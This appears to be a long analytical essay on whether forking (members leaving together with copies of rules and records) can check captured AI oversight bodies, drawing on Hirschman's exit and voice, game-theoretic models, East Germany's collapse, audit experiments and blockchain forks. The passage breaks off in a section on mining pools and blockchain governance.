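# Forking and exit as the final check on captured AI oversight bodies

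## Captured overseers and the option to split off

An AI oversight body is an organisation whose job is to check the conduct of those who build or use artificial intelligence. Examples include regulators, government institutes that test new models, and company boards that can veto a release. Such a body is captured when the interests it should check come to control it. The people who work in the body or depend on it can then complain or leave. Less often, they leave together, take a copy of the rules and records, and carry on the work under new control. Software developers call this a fork. It is an open question whether forking could still serve as a check once all the official ones have failed, and most of the evidence comes from outside AI.

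Overseers need overseers. A ministry watches the testing institute, a legislature watches the ministry, and voters, in theory, watch the legislature. Any of them can be captured. Adding another overseer at the top may well slow would-be captors by giving them one more office to win over, but someone then has to watch the new office. The economist Leonid Hurwicz gave this old problem of who guards the guardians a mathematical form. Adding a layer in the middle creates the same problem. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes placing private regulators between governments and AI companies, but governments would still have to oversee those regulators, and would need their own money and technical staff to do it. The paper cites credit rating agencies as a warning, since they had no formal government oversight and were protected from liability for their mistakes.

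Most constitutions have courts, legislatures and ministries check one another, rather than placing each overseer under a higher one. This works better than a hierarchy as long as no single interest captures all of them. Forking differs from both arrangements because staff, members and users hold the power to do it, and no further office is needed to guard that power, though they may not be able to use it in practice.

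### What counts as capture, and how it happens

George Stigler, the economist who formalised the theory of regulatory capture, held that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and runs mainly for its benefit, a line that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, find this much too sweeping. They reserve the term "capture" for cases where an industry knowingly and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, and they distinguish weak capture from strong. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the good that a regulator does, but the public is still better off than with no regulator. Under strong capture, the public would do better to abolish the body or replace it entirely. A fork is an expensive kind of replacement, so repair is probably the better choice for a weakly captured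 body.

Groups other than industry can also capture an oversight body. Carpenter and Moss use "industry" as shorthand and allow for capture by unions and activists. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds schools, health care, lawyers and the media, which have reason to pressure an AI regulator because AI may threaten their livelihoods. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) raises concerns about governments, and treats a regulator that becomes a threat in its own right as the inverse of capture. The source of the pressure makes little difference to people who rely on honest test results. Capture here therefore means control of an oversight body, open or hidden, by the interests it exists to check or by anyone else who diverts it from its purpose.

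There are four main routes to that control: appointments, money, information and the mandate.

Whoever can fire the heads of a body has influence over them. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that Congress may not limit the president to removing members of the Federal Trade Commission "for cause", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The decision overruled a 1935 precedent. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) described it as a major expansion of presidential control over parts of government once seen as a check on the president. A commissioner who can lose the post at any time has a reason to please the president, even if the president never fires anyone. This does not show that anyone has captured the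 commission.

The effect of money is easier to measure. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential must have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant picks and pays its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants. Under the ordinary arrangement, 29% of audits falsely put a plant's pollution below the legal limit. Plants often paid less for an audit than its measurements should have cost, which suggests that some auditors never took them. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditor, paid a flat fee from a central pool, sent a second team to recheck a sample of readings and, in the second year, tied pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants then cut their emissions.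 The four changes were made together, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of who pays, but it does show that a whole system of inspectors can become unreliable without anybody taking it over.

A regulator that cannot inspect an industry independently has to rely on what the industry tells it. *Regulatory Markets* lists this dependence among the subtler mechanisms of capture, and cites the Federal Aviation Administration's poor oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice within five months. The agency had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. *Law Proofing the Future* points out that AI looks more exposed than most fields because the technology moves fast and a few firms hold most of the knowledge and resources. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts on AI policy in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. Agenda-setting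 came up as a channel of industry influence in 15 of 17 interviews, and information management in nine.

The last route to capture is to leave an overseer's staff in place and change what they may do or whom they answer to. On 22 July 2025 Ukraine's parliament passed a law that gave the prosecutor general wide authority over the country's two anti-corruption bodies, one that investigates high officials and one that prosecutes them. The prosecutor general is a political appointee, the Kyiv Independent noted. The amendments were introduced, passed and signed by the president on the same day, Human Rights Watch (2025) recounted. Sometimes a request is enough to change whom staff answer to. By November 2026 officials at the US government's AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

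### Exit, voice and fork

In Ukraine the change lasted nine days. On the evening of the vote, crowds in the largest cities held the first anti-government protests since the start of the war. The European Union and the International Monetary Fund warned that they might withhold funding, including $4.8 billion from the IMF. On 31 July parliament reversed most of the law by 331 votes to none. OSW's *Ukraine* (2025), an analysis from a Warsaw research centre, attributes the reversal to both the protests and the funding warnings.

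That was voice, which means trying to change an organisation from within by complaint, vote or protest. In this case, foreign lenders backed the attempt. The usual alternative is exit, which means leaving the organisation or no longer using it. Both terms come from the economist Albert Hirschman. In *Exit, voice, and forking*, Berg and Berg (2020) add another option, the fork, which they describe as a group exit in which the leavers copy existing institutions, so that the old and new societies share a history up to the split and then diverge.

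Suppose half the staff of a testing institute decide that its ministry has captured it. If they resign, the institute keeps its name and tests, and probably fills their posts with more pliable people. If they found a rival laboratory from scratch, they escape the ministry's influence but have no past results, agreed methods or members. If they take the test suite, rulebook, past results and a good share of the member organisations, and continue from where the institute stood before the ministry interfered, they have forked it. They can then claim with some justification that theirs is the real institute, though the other side will claim the same.

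Berg and Berg apply the idea of forking very broadly. They count British settlement in Australia as a successful fork of Britain, although the convicts had no choice about going and the settlers dispossessed the people already there. Their example of a failed fork is New Australia, a colony that Australians founded in Paraguay in 1893. They argue that anyone may copy the common law or the idea of a parliament because nobody owns them. That is true of rules, but much less true of buildings, budgets and police powers.

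### Ledgers, licences and weights

Much of the evidence on forking comes from blockchains. A blockchain is a shared ledger of who holds what, and many computers, called nodes, keep identical copies of it. New transactions go into blocks, and each block contains a cryptographic summary of the one before it, so anyone can check the chain back to its beginning. On Bitcoin, miners compete to add blocks by using computing power. Other chains use validators, who typically lock up a deposit instead. The ledger tracks units called tokens, which can carry power as well as value. *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a common design in which users vote for the delegates who add blocks. If votes are weighted by tokens, anyone who gathers enough tokens can choose the delegates.

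All nodes must agree on which blocks are valid. A hard fork loosens the rules to allow some blocks that the old software would reject, so everyone has to install new software to follow it. A soft fork tightens the rules, and the old software still accepts the resulting blocks. For example, doubling the maximum block size is a hard fork, while halving it is a soft fork. Most hard forks are routine upgrades. A hard fork splits the chain only when some people adopt the change and others permanently refuse, which leaves two ledgers with a shared history. Anyone who held ten tokens before the split then holds ten on each ledger.

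A blockchain project can be copied with or without its ledger. Coin Center, a US cryptocurrency policy group, explains that Litecoin's developers took Bitcoin's software and started an empty record, while Bitcoin Cash kept the existing record too. Both copies were lawful because Bitcoin's open-source licence already allows anyone to copy and change the code. This advance permission matters a good deal if the people currently in charge are the problem, because nobody needs their approval to make a copy.

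The nearest thing in AI to a ledger or a codebase is a trained model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Outsiders can copy a model only if its developer publishes the weights, and they need enough computing power to run it.

### Five questions

If an overseer's capture stays hidden or arguable, nobody will leave, or only a few will and the rest will dismiss them as cranks. In 1892 Richard Olney, a lawyer for big corporations, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the commission that regulated railroads, because it satisfied the public's wish for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". The letter shows why a captor would want to leave a body outwardly intact, though Carpenter and Moss rightly object that it proves nothing about how the commission later behaved. To prove capture, they require an account of the public interest that evidence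 could refute, a shift in policy away from that interest, and deliberate action by the special interest that plausibly caused a good part of the shift. Few people could establish all that while it was happening. Even experts who are looking for capture see different things. For *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues had two members of their team read each of 100 news articles and mark which of 27 mechanisms of capture appeared. Before discussion, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and had nothing in common in 35.

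A group that leaves a captured oversight body may be able to copy its records, but not its external assets. External assets, such as deposits, computers and legal powers, are things that the captured body controls and that a copy does not include. Ukraine's anti-corruption detectives, for example, might have left with their case files, but not with the legal power to search a house. A fork without these assets may be useful only as an archive.

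A fork also needs enough people to move together. Many systems have a network effect, in that each user gets more out of them as more people join, so the first to leave lose the most. Every member of a body may prefer the fork and still stay, because each expects the others to stay. This deadlock breaks when the fork has legitimacy, which here means that people accept it because each expects the others to accept it too. Without legitimacy, only the fork's most fervent supporters leave the old body.

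People who split off also need recognition from the outsiders who can give their new body practical effect. When a blockchain splits, customers who keep their tokens at an exchange get the new ones only if the exchange passes them on. If honest auditors in Gujarat had formed a breakaway group, even accurate pollution reports would have changed nothing unless the state's pollution board accepted them.

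All this has to happen in time. Nine days was quick enough in Ukraine, but if a body is supposed to stop a dangerous product before its release, a fork that takes a year may come too late to prevent harm, some of which can't be reversed.

A "no" to any one of these five questions can defeat the check, even if the other answers are "yes". If each had a 70% chance of a "yes", and the chances were independent, all five would be "yes" about 17% of the time. The chances are not independent, because blatant capture is easier both to notice and to rally people against, and early recognition by one important outsider can lead members to move to the fork. The threat of a fork may also restrain those in control without anyone leaving, but only if they believe that the answers would be "yes".

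### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can explain why people would stay or leave, and formal models can give the exact conditions under which the threat of a fork restrains whoever is in charge, but neither can establish that real people meet those conditions. Experiments can test this to a limited extent. Duflo and colleagues could conclude that their reform caused auditors to report more truthfully because they used random assignment, though they warn that the result may not hold in other sectors or countries. Laboratory studies of group exit are further limited because the stakes are small and leaving takes minutes.

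Case histories involve real stakes and let one follow all five questions through a single event. But the famous blockchain splits are few, and they are famous because they were dramatic. Counting forks across many projects corrects for that, but the results depend on which projects are counted, as two studies cited by Berg and Berg show. One covered 566 forked programs on a large hosting site and identified a motive for 381. Only four of those forks came from community disagreements or breaches of trust. The other looked at 26 larger, more mature projects and attributed 46% of the forks to governance problems or cultural differences. The first study probably found so few because small projects have little control worth fighting over, not because people almost never fork to escape bad control.

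Breakaway bodies in fields such as public health and sport are the most similar to an AI oversight body, since they had to win over governments and institutions rather than software users. They are also the hardest to count, because most of those that folded in their first year left no trace. Websites and historians document the survivors, but no one can work out a success rate from those alone.

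## The theory of exit and voice

Most theory about leaving an organisation goes back to Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book on what members and customers do when a firm, a union or a state gets worse. Hirschman wrote it partly to correct other economists, who tended to think that leaving was enough. Milton Friedman favoured school vouchers because parents could express their views of a school by withdrawing their children, without using "cumbrous political channels". Schoppa recounts in *Taking Voice Seriously* (2022) that Hirschman objected that parents could express their views more directly by stating them.

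### Why the best critics leave first

In Hirschman's argument, when an organisation's quality declines, some of the members who notice leave and some complain. Managers can learn that something is wrong from the money or support the organisation loses when members leave, and they can learn what it is from the complaints. If they respond, quality recovers. Loyalty, by which Hirschman meant attachment to the organisation, makes members stay for a while after others would have left, and they use the time to press for improvement.

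The people who leave first are often the ones whose complaints would have been most useful. Hirschman's example is a public school that gets worse. The parents who care most about teaching move their children to a private school if they can afford it. They could have told the public school where it was failing. The parents who remain either mind less or cannot pay. The school can see that pupils are leaving, but it loses little money and no longer hears from its best-informed critics. Hirschman thought a tight monopoly might be preferable here, since demanding parents with nowhere else to go would have to stay and argue.

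The people in charge may even welcome the departures. In Schoppa's summary of Hirschman, school officials might welcome the quieter life they could lead once the complainers had gone. A monopolist can likewise welcome a small competitor that draws off its most troublesome customers while the rest keep paying. Hirschman saw a political version of this in Latin America, where rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile. He wrote that the right of asylum, which the region's republics granted generously, could almost count as a "conspiracy in restraint of voice". By the same logic, a minister who has captured a testing institute would probably be glad if its most stubborn scientists resigned.

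The political theorist Brian Barry objected that Hirschman used loyalty as an "ad hoc equation-filler" that could explain almost any outcome. Barry also pointed out that people make two decisions, whether to leave and whether to speak up, so they can resign noisily or stay in silence. A fork is normally a noisy exit, because its organisers have to persuade others to join them.

A more important difficulty for captured bodies is that Hirschman thought of decline as an accident, which managers would want to repair once they knew about it. In a captured body, the person who receives the complaint may have arranged the decline. That person already knows about it and will change course only if continuing becomes worse for them than stopping.

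### A game of threats

In *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) build a game that assumes the harm is deliberate. A government has taken a benefit worth 1 from a citizen (or group of citizens), who can leave, complain or stay silent. Leaving gives her E, the value of what she can get elsewhere, and staying silent gives her 0. She loses c by complaining, whether or not it works. The government gains L if she stays, perhaps because she votes for it or invests in the economy. If she complains, the government either returns the benefit or ignores her, and if it ignores her she can still leave or stay. "Loyalty" in this game means that she stays and behaves as before, whatever she feels about the government.

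The table gives the payoffs in general and for two examples. In both examples, L is 2 and c is 0.2, and only the value of leaving differs. Each pair lists the citizen's payoff before the government's.

| What happens | General payoffs | E = 0.3 | E = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | E; 1 | 0.3; 1 | −0.1; 1 |
| She stays silent | 0; 1 + L | 0; 3 | 0; 3 |
| She complains and gets the benefit back | 1 − c; L | 0.8; 2 | 0.8; 2 |
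| She complains, the government ignores her, she leaves | E − c; 1 | 0.1; 1 | −0.3; 1 |
| She complains, the government ignores her, she stays | −c; 1 + L | −0.2; 3 | −0.2; 3 |

We can solve the game by working backwards from the last decision. After a failed complaint, a citizen gets E − c if she leaves and −c if she stays, so she leaves if E > 0. The government can foresee this. If she would stay, it gets 1 + L from ignoring her and L from giving in, so it ignores her however much it values her. If she would leave, ignoring her gives it 1, so it gives in when L > 1. At the start, a citizen who expects the government to give in gets 1 − c from complaining and E from leaving, so she complains when c < 1 − E and is indifferent when the two sides are equal. Voice therefore succeeds when E > 0, L > 1 and c < 1 − E.

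With E = 0.3, all three conditions hold. If the citizen complained and the government ignored her, she would leave, since 0.1 is better than −0.2. The government would then get 1, but it gets 2 by giving in, so it gives in. She expects this and complains, because 0.8 is better than the 0.3 she would get by leaving at once.

If E falls to −0.1, a citizen whose complaint has failed would stay, since −0.2 is better than −0.3. The government can therefore ignore her and collect 3. Complaining would only lower her payoff by 0.2, so she says nothing. Her grievance, what she loses by complaining, and how much the government values her have not changed. She has lost all her influence because what she could get elsewhere went from slightly better than staying to slightly worse.

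A good alternative does not guarantee influence either. If E stays at 0.3 but L falls to 0.8, the government would rather keep the benefit than the citizen, and she leaves without complaining. If L is 2 but E rises to 0.9, she also leaves without complaining, although the government would have given in, because she gets 0.9 by leaving and would get only 0.8 by complaining. Clark and colleagues compare her to wealthy parents who could force a public school to reform but send their children to private schools.

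They then add an earlier move, in which the government decides whether to take the benefit at all. If the government depends on the citizen and she has a good alternative, it leaves the benefit alone, because taking it would mean having to return it or lose her. The threat to leave then works without anyone making it. This is the best theoretical case for forking as a check, but it also makes the check hard to observe. If an oversight body's members are silent, their power to leave may have kept the body honest, or they may have nowhere to go and know that complaining is useless.

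A fork could change both E and L. Suppose that members of a testing institute would get −0.1 by leaving alone and without past results, but 0.3 by leaving together with copies of the records. The right to copy would then turn the game's powerless citizen into one the government has to listen to. Leaving together also raises L, because the people in charge may hardly notice one resignation but cannot run the institute without half its staff. These numbers assume that the members can organise a joint departure, which depends on how many each expects to join. Clark and colleagues set that problem aside.

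### What happened in East Germany

Clark and colleagues use the collapse of East Germany to illustrate the game. By 1961, they write, its government had recognised that it needed its citizens to keep the economy going, and it built the Berlin Wall. In the game's terms, this left L high and pushed E below zero. For most of the next 28 years people stayed quiet, and most outside observers thought the regime stable. In May 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a way out, and by the autumn mass protests had begun. Bleiker (1993), in *The Power-Devolving Potential of Nonviolent Struggle*, puts the crowd in Leipzig on 23 October at 300,000 and the one in East Berlin on 4 November at more than half a million. On 9 November the government opened the borders. The speed of the collapse surprised many specialists, as Pfaff notes in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse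 of East Germany* (2006).

Hirschman's book treated exit and voice largely as rivals, so an open border should have reduced discontent. Detlef Pollack, a sociologist at the University of Leipzig, pointed out that events in East Germany contradicted this. Hirschman took the criticism seriously, and in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993) he concluded that mass flight and mass protest had combined to bring down the regime, in a more complex pattern than most earlier studies had found.

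Some of what he collected does not fit the game either. The game has one citizen, who complains because she might leave. Many of the Leipzig protesters wanted to stay. A newspaper report from September 1989 that Hirschman cites described those who wanted to leave and those who wanted reform going separate ways at a demonstration. One slogan was "We're staying here", which activists told him in 1992 could mean "You won't get rid of us". The departure of some people seems to have strengthened the complaints of others, who may not have wanted to leave. That is encouraging for forks, since a group that leaves could strengthen the critics who remain. But the school example suggests the opposite, and neither theory lets us predict which will happen.

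East Germans also had an unusually good alternative in West Germany, which was richer, democratic and already established. People who leave a captured oversight body will rarely find a better one that already exists, and would otherwise have to build one themselves.

Schoppa makes a broader criticism of the game. He accepts that people have power when they can leave easily, but argues that they can also gain power when they cannot leave, because being trapped together pushes them to organise. He borrows an example of a dictator who wonders whether it is safe to multiply water charges by five. Nobody can do without water, so the increase hurts everyone at once, and people who had been waiting for others to protest may all protest together. Schoppa thinks people are in the worst position between these extremes, when leaving is easy enough to draw off some of those who would have organised a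 protest, but not easy enough to frighten those in charge.

Clark and colleagues do not refute this, since their game begins after people have organised. The same is true of the other formal treatment Schoppa discusses, Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (2006). In that model, leaders can prevent a damaging departure by changing policy, and members who have invested in the ability to help set policy get a share of what everyone saves by avoiding the departure. Both models explain what an organised group can win, but not how it forms. East Germany before 1989 is a difficult case for Schoppa's argument, because decades of blocked exit produced mostly silence, though he could reply that repression made organising unusually dangerous.

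Most oversight bodies are probably in Schoppa's middle zone. Leading scientists can find other work, while junior staff and the people the body protects usually cannot. A fork helps if enough of these people leave together, but if only the scientists leave, it helps the captor.

### Forking as a third option

Berg and Berg add a third method, the fork, to Hirschman's exit and voice. People who leave by forking can keep most of the old rules and change the ones they object to, so they depend less on finding a better organisation elsewhere and don't have to design a completely new one.

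Berg and Berg's two historical examples, colonial Australia and New Australia, changed the rules they inherited in very different ways. The British colony founded at Port Jackson, in what is now Sydney, in January 1788 copied much of British law but changed parts of it. Felons in Britain were "civilly dead" and could not own property or sue, but convicts in the colony could do both until 1820. Over the following decades the colonists adopted jury trials and parliaments, and resisted attempts to set up a local aristocracy. Australia later became rich, and Berg and Berg call it a "remarkably successful fork".

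William Lane, a labour journalist and a leader of the 1891 shearers' strike, founded the colony of New Australia in Paraguay. He had failed to get land for a settlement in Australia, and Paraguay's government wanted immigrants. The first colonists left in 1893, intending to own all productive property in common and share any surplus equally. Lane admitted only white, English-speaking teetotallers who had never been disloyal to the labour movement. Common ownership went badly from the start. On the first voyage, the colonists lost most of the cutlery because nobody looked after it. In May 1894 Lane left to found another colony, Cosme, 72 kilometres to the south, which introduced wages almost immediately. By 1897 New Australia had almost completely gone back to private ownership. The two colonies together probably never had more than 350 people.

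Berg and Berg attribute the difference to the kind of changes each group made. The Port Jackson settlers altered British institutions because circumstances forced them to, whereas Lane altered Australian ones to suit a philosophy. This explanation is plausible, and it favours forks that change little. But two cases cannot establish it, especially when the groups had such unequal support. The British government gave its colony a governor and a detachment of marines, and colonial governments later paid migrants to come, while Lane had no comparable help.

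Berg and Berg's measure of success is a more serious problem. Between 750,000 and 800,000 people already lived in Australia in 1788. They had no say in the new settlement, and the colonists deliberately took their property rights. Berg and Berg call this devastating, but they judge the settlement by how its copied institutions developed and how the settlers prospered. By that standard, a fork can succeed while doing terrible harm to people outside it. A breakaway overseer could likewise keep its staff, attract funds and last for decades without protecting anyone.

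The Australian case is also weak evidence that forking restrains those in power. The British government started the colony itself, to relieve its crowded prisons after American independence meant it could no longer send convicts there. The removal of the convicts looks more like the exile of Latin American dissidents, because the authorities got rid of people they did not want. Australia did influence Britain by example much later. Berg and Berg note that Australian colonies tried the secret ballot and votes for women before Britain adopted them. A successful fork can show that a reform is practical even if the original body never feared losing anyone, but this influence may take decades.

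### Whose exit counts

In the game, the citizen is whoever has lost a benefit, whether or not she deserved it. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the government may have taken away her ability to exploit other people, and that others may call her complaint a special interest. The three conditions for successful voice apply equally to a family that has lost its clean water and to a factory that has lost permission to pollute that water.

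An oversight body deals with both. Suppose that a pollution inspectorate depends on fees from factories, which can choose a different inspector. Local residents pay it nothing but can take their complaints to a newspaper. Let E be 0.3 for each side, and let 1 be what the inspectorate would gain by refusing either side's demands. On that scale, it values the factories' continued custom at 2 and the residents' continued trust at 0.4. The factories therefore get their way and the residents do not, although both can leave. Residents who cannot go anywhere else are weaker still. The inspectorate could regard itself as independent throughout.

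The people an overseer protects can therefore discipline it by leaving if it needs them, but those it regulates can also use exit to make it favour them. The audit experiment in Gujarat dealt with a version of this problem, since a plant with an assigned auditor could no longer switch to a more lenient one. The theory would recommend this approach because it takes the exit option away from the regulated.

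Regulated firms often have the better exit option because money moves more easily than people. Clark and colleagues give this as one reason why the US government rescued banks quickly in 2008 but hesitated over carmakers, whose factories are harder to move. They add that powerful groups rarely need to complain, and cite the Wallenbergs, a Swedish family that reportedly controlled 40% of the country's stock market in the late 1990s and whose motto translates as "To be, not to be seen". When AI companies threaten to relocate, the pressure on their overseers is visible. But if the credible possibility of departure is enough to make an overseer lenient, an investigator looking for bribes or lobbying may find nothing.

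Regulated firms can also fork an overseer. They could copy a strict body's rulebook, soften a few clauses and invite one another to join, perhaps keeping enough of the old procedures to look respectable. Berg and Berg's definition would cover both this and a walkout by honest inspectors. A right to copy the rules therefore helps the people the rules protect only if the new body depends more on those people, or on outsiders who act for them, than on the firms it inspects.

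## Formal models of when a fork restrains those in control

Clark and colleagues' game has one citizen, who can decide alone whether to leave. An oversight body has many members, and each will want to know what the others will do before giving up a place in it. Several formal models of this problem reach different conclusions about whether the option to leave restrains a captor, mostly because they use different assumptions about what leavers can take with them and how people expect others to act.

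### Where the chain of guardians can end

In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) starts with the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to post guards over wives because nobody could trust the guards. Each guard would need another guard, and "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". Hurwicz thought Juvenal was too pessimistic and offered several ways for the chain of guards to end.

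Honest people with enough power or standing, whom Hurwicz called "intervenors", can discipline the guards below them. Ambitious people can do so too. Hurwicz described an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher, unelected officials set up a sting that also helped their own careers. Guards can also watch each other in a circle, where the first watches the treasure and the third guard, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. Hurwicz noted that this works if being watched is enough to make a guard behave. That is a large assumption, and the circle provides no check on a captor who wins over all three guards.

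Hurwicz's remaining solution comes closest to a fork. Voters can remove a corrupt supervisor, and they need no guardian above them because they suffer from the corruption themselves. He wrote that this takes "merely an aroused public", but he did not explain how a public becomes aroused when each person would rather leave the effort to others.

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, models the policing of officials as a coordination problem among citizens. He argues that limits on officials last only if officials find it in their own interest to respect them. An official who expects citizens to act together against an abuse will avoid committing it, and citizens will act together if each expects the rest to do so. These shared expectations can restrain officials without a final guardian to oversee all the others.

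Legitimacy, in the sense introduced earlier, rests on the same kind of expectation. The definition comes from a 2021 essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs as well as record payments. In *Proof of Stake*, a collection of his essays, Buterin gives the example of a registry of names ending in ".eth". Seven well-known people hold the keys to it, and any four of them could assign the best names to themselves. Buterin is sure that the rest of the community would then ostracise them and set up a new registry with the original owners restored, and that software developers would switch to it. If he is right, the keyholders have very little practical power despite their full technical control of the registry.

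Legitimacy can protect a captor just as well. Buterin's sources of legitimacy include fairness and good results, but also brute force and continuity, since people tend to keep accepting what they already accept. A captor who takes over quietly inherits that acceptance. A fork that keeps the old rules and records can claim continuity too, but it has to persuade people to move, while anyone who does nothing stays with the captor.

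### A worked example

Suppose that membership of an oversight body is worth 10 to each member if everyone belongs, and proportionally less if fewer do. Moving to a fork lowers a member's payoff by 1. The captor takes an amount t from each member who stays, perhaps in fees or through biased decisions. Members can also quit both bodies, for a payoff of 0.

Each member gets 10 − t if everyone stays and 10 − 1 = 9 if everyone moves. Members who can coordinate will therefore move whenever t is above 1, so the captor can take at most 1. A member who expects to move alone would get −1, because an empty fork is worth nothing and moving still subtracts 1. The fork then doesn't restrain the captor, who can take up to 10 before members would rather quit. The fork's quality and the loss from moving are the same in both cases, but the captor can take ten times as much when members don't expect each other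 to move.

Most real members would expect something in between. If a share x of people is in the fork, moving gives a member 10x − 1 and staying gives 10(1 − x) − t, so moving is better when x is greater than (11 − t)/20.

| Captor takes (t) | Moving pays once more than this share moves | Each gets if all stay | Each gets if all move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 40% | 7 | 9 |
| 5 | 30% | 5 | 9 |
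| 7 | 20% | 3 | 9 |
| 9 | 10% | 1 | 9 |

At t = 3, a member who expects 30% to move would get 2 by moving and 4 by staying, while one who expects 50% to move would get 4 by moving and 2 by staying. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling, so everyone may stay or everyone may move, although all would be better off moving. Organisers only have to convince members that more than 40% will move, which they could do by collecting pledges that bind nobody until enough members have signed. Bitcoin's developers have used a similar device for rule changes, which took effect only after 95% of miners had signalled support.

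The threshold falls as the captor gets greedier, so a careful captor would take small amounts steadily. Models of revolt also tend to produce all-or-nothing results. *Missing Discussions* (Gitmez, Robinson and Shadmehr, 2024), a study of limits on rulers in Islamic political thought, uses a model in which citizens revolt if their own cost of doing so is below a cutoff. When costs are nearly the same for all citizens, either almost everyone revolts or almost nobody does. A slight change in the general level of cost can then set off a mass revolt, which might help explain why collapses such as East Germany's surprise specialists.

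A captor can also take from only some members. The differences among Weingast's citizens make it hard for them to coordinate without help, and the example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the captor takes 3 from each of an unlucky 30% of members and nothing from the rest. If all the victims leave together, each gets 2 in the fork, compared with 7 if they all stay, so the captor can raise the charge to 8 before they gain by leaving as a group. That comes to 2.4 per member across the whole body, more than the 1 that a captor could take if all members paid and all could move together. The other 70% would join the victims only if they expected more than 55% of members to move, or if they believed the captor would later take from them too.

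### What the leavers cannot take

The example assumes that a full fork is worth as much as the old body. Suppose the captor keeps deposits or legal powers worth 4 to each member, so that a fork with everyone in it is worth only 6. After the cost of moving, each member gets 5. Even if members coordinate perfectly, they will put up with a captor who takes up to 5 from each of them. Each unit of value that cannot be copied lets the captor take one more unit.

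Two of Buterin's examples show the same difference. On Tezos, a blockchain with its own ledger, token holders vote on changes to the rules. If an attacker captured the voting, the users could copy the chain and leave, and their only loss would be the considerable effort of coordinating the move. MakerDAO is a lending program that runs on Ethereum and holds its borrowers' ether, Ethereum's currency, as security. Its users could copy the program too, but Ethereum's ledger would still record the ether as locked in the old version. Only a change to Ethereum itself could release it, and many people who had never used MakerDAO would have to agree to that change.

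Buterin made an early version of this argument in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015), where he wrote that a system can copy itself only if it controls nothing of value in the layer beneath it. Few oversight bodies would meet this condition. A testing institute's bank account, lease and legal mandate all depend on outside institutions, and its members cannot copy a bank or a legislature.

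### Buying votes, and making the sale expensive

Systems that hold external assets need a way to make decisions internally, and many use token-weighted votes. Buterin explained why these votes are cheap to buy. Suppose a harmful decision would cost each of 1,000 voters an amount D, and any one vote has probability p of deciding the outcome. A voter who sells for a bribe B gains B but loses D × p on average, so selling pays if B > D × p. Each sold vote costs the whole group 1,000 × D × p on average, so the group loses unless B is at least that much.

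Suppose that each of 1,000 voters would lose $100 (D) if an attack succeeded, and that each vote has a 1% chance (p) of deciding the outcome. A voter then gains by selling for anything over $1, but the sale costs the other 999 voters an average of $999 in total. An attacker who paid 501 voters $2 each would spend $1,002 to do $100,000 of damage. The price of a vote could fall further during the attack, because voters who think the attacker already has a majority will put p at almost zero.

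Few enthusiasts would openly take money to wreck a project they like, but the sale of their votes can be disguised as a loan. An attacker can put up ether as collateral, borrow tokens from a lending platform, vote with them and return them. The attacker has votes but no stake in the tokens' later value, and the lender may think of the loan as a way to earn interest. Buterin thought such attacks had been rarer than the arithmetic implies because communities were close-knit, large holders knew one another, and the markets for borrowing votes were immature. He expected these protections to weaken.

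He proposed several remedies. One is to delay decisions by, say, 90 days, so that people who object can leave before the decision takes effect. Another is to make forking easier, which reduces what a captor can gain. A fork can also wipe out the tokens that voted for the abuse, as users did when they forked the Steem blockchain in 2020. In the example, suppose a voter holds tokens worth $100 and sees a 10% chance that a successful fork will destroy them. The average cost of selling the vote then rises by $10, from $1 to $11. However, that 10% depends on whether people would join the fork, which is the same problem of expectations. A captor with enough followers could also use the penalty against critics.

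Buterin's 2015 proposal would build the fork into the voting. A group of people vote on a fact, such as the temperature in San Francisco, and everyone who sides with the majority earns a fee, say $1. Because a computer program cannot tell an honest majority from a bribed one, any voter can bet $50 that the result is wrong, which splits the system into two copies, one for each answer. Each copy rewards those who voted for its answer and fines those who voted against it.

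Suppose most voters are lying. A voter who joins them earns $1, and one who tells the truth without raising the alarm earns nothing. One who tells the truth and raises the alarm earns $55, provided that users then choose the honest copy. Raising a false alarm against an honest majority costs $60. Since anyone could easily profit by exposing a lying majority, none should be expected to form, and nobody should ever need to raise the alarm.

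This is the most optimistic of the models. It assumes that users quickly abandon the dishonest copy, which Buterin admits is a "maximally generous assumption". People can probably do that when the disputed claim is a temperature of four billion degrees, but they would find it much harder if the dispute were over whether an inspector had been a little too lenient.

### Why capture can persist when users can leave

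Ferreira, Li and Nikolowa (2019), in *Corporate Capture of Blockchain Governance*, are pessimistic about chains that use mining. Most miners buy specialised machines and join a pool, a company that charges a fee, pays them a steady income and decides how to use their computing power. Miners vote on rule changes by directing that power, so the pool in effect casts their votes.

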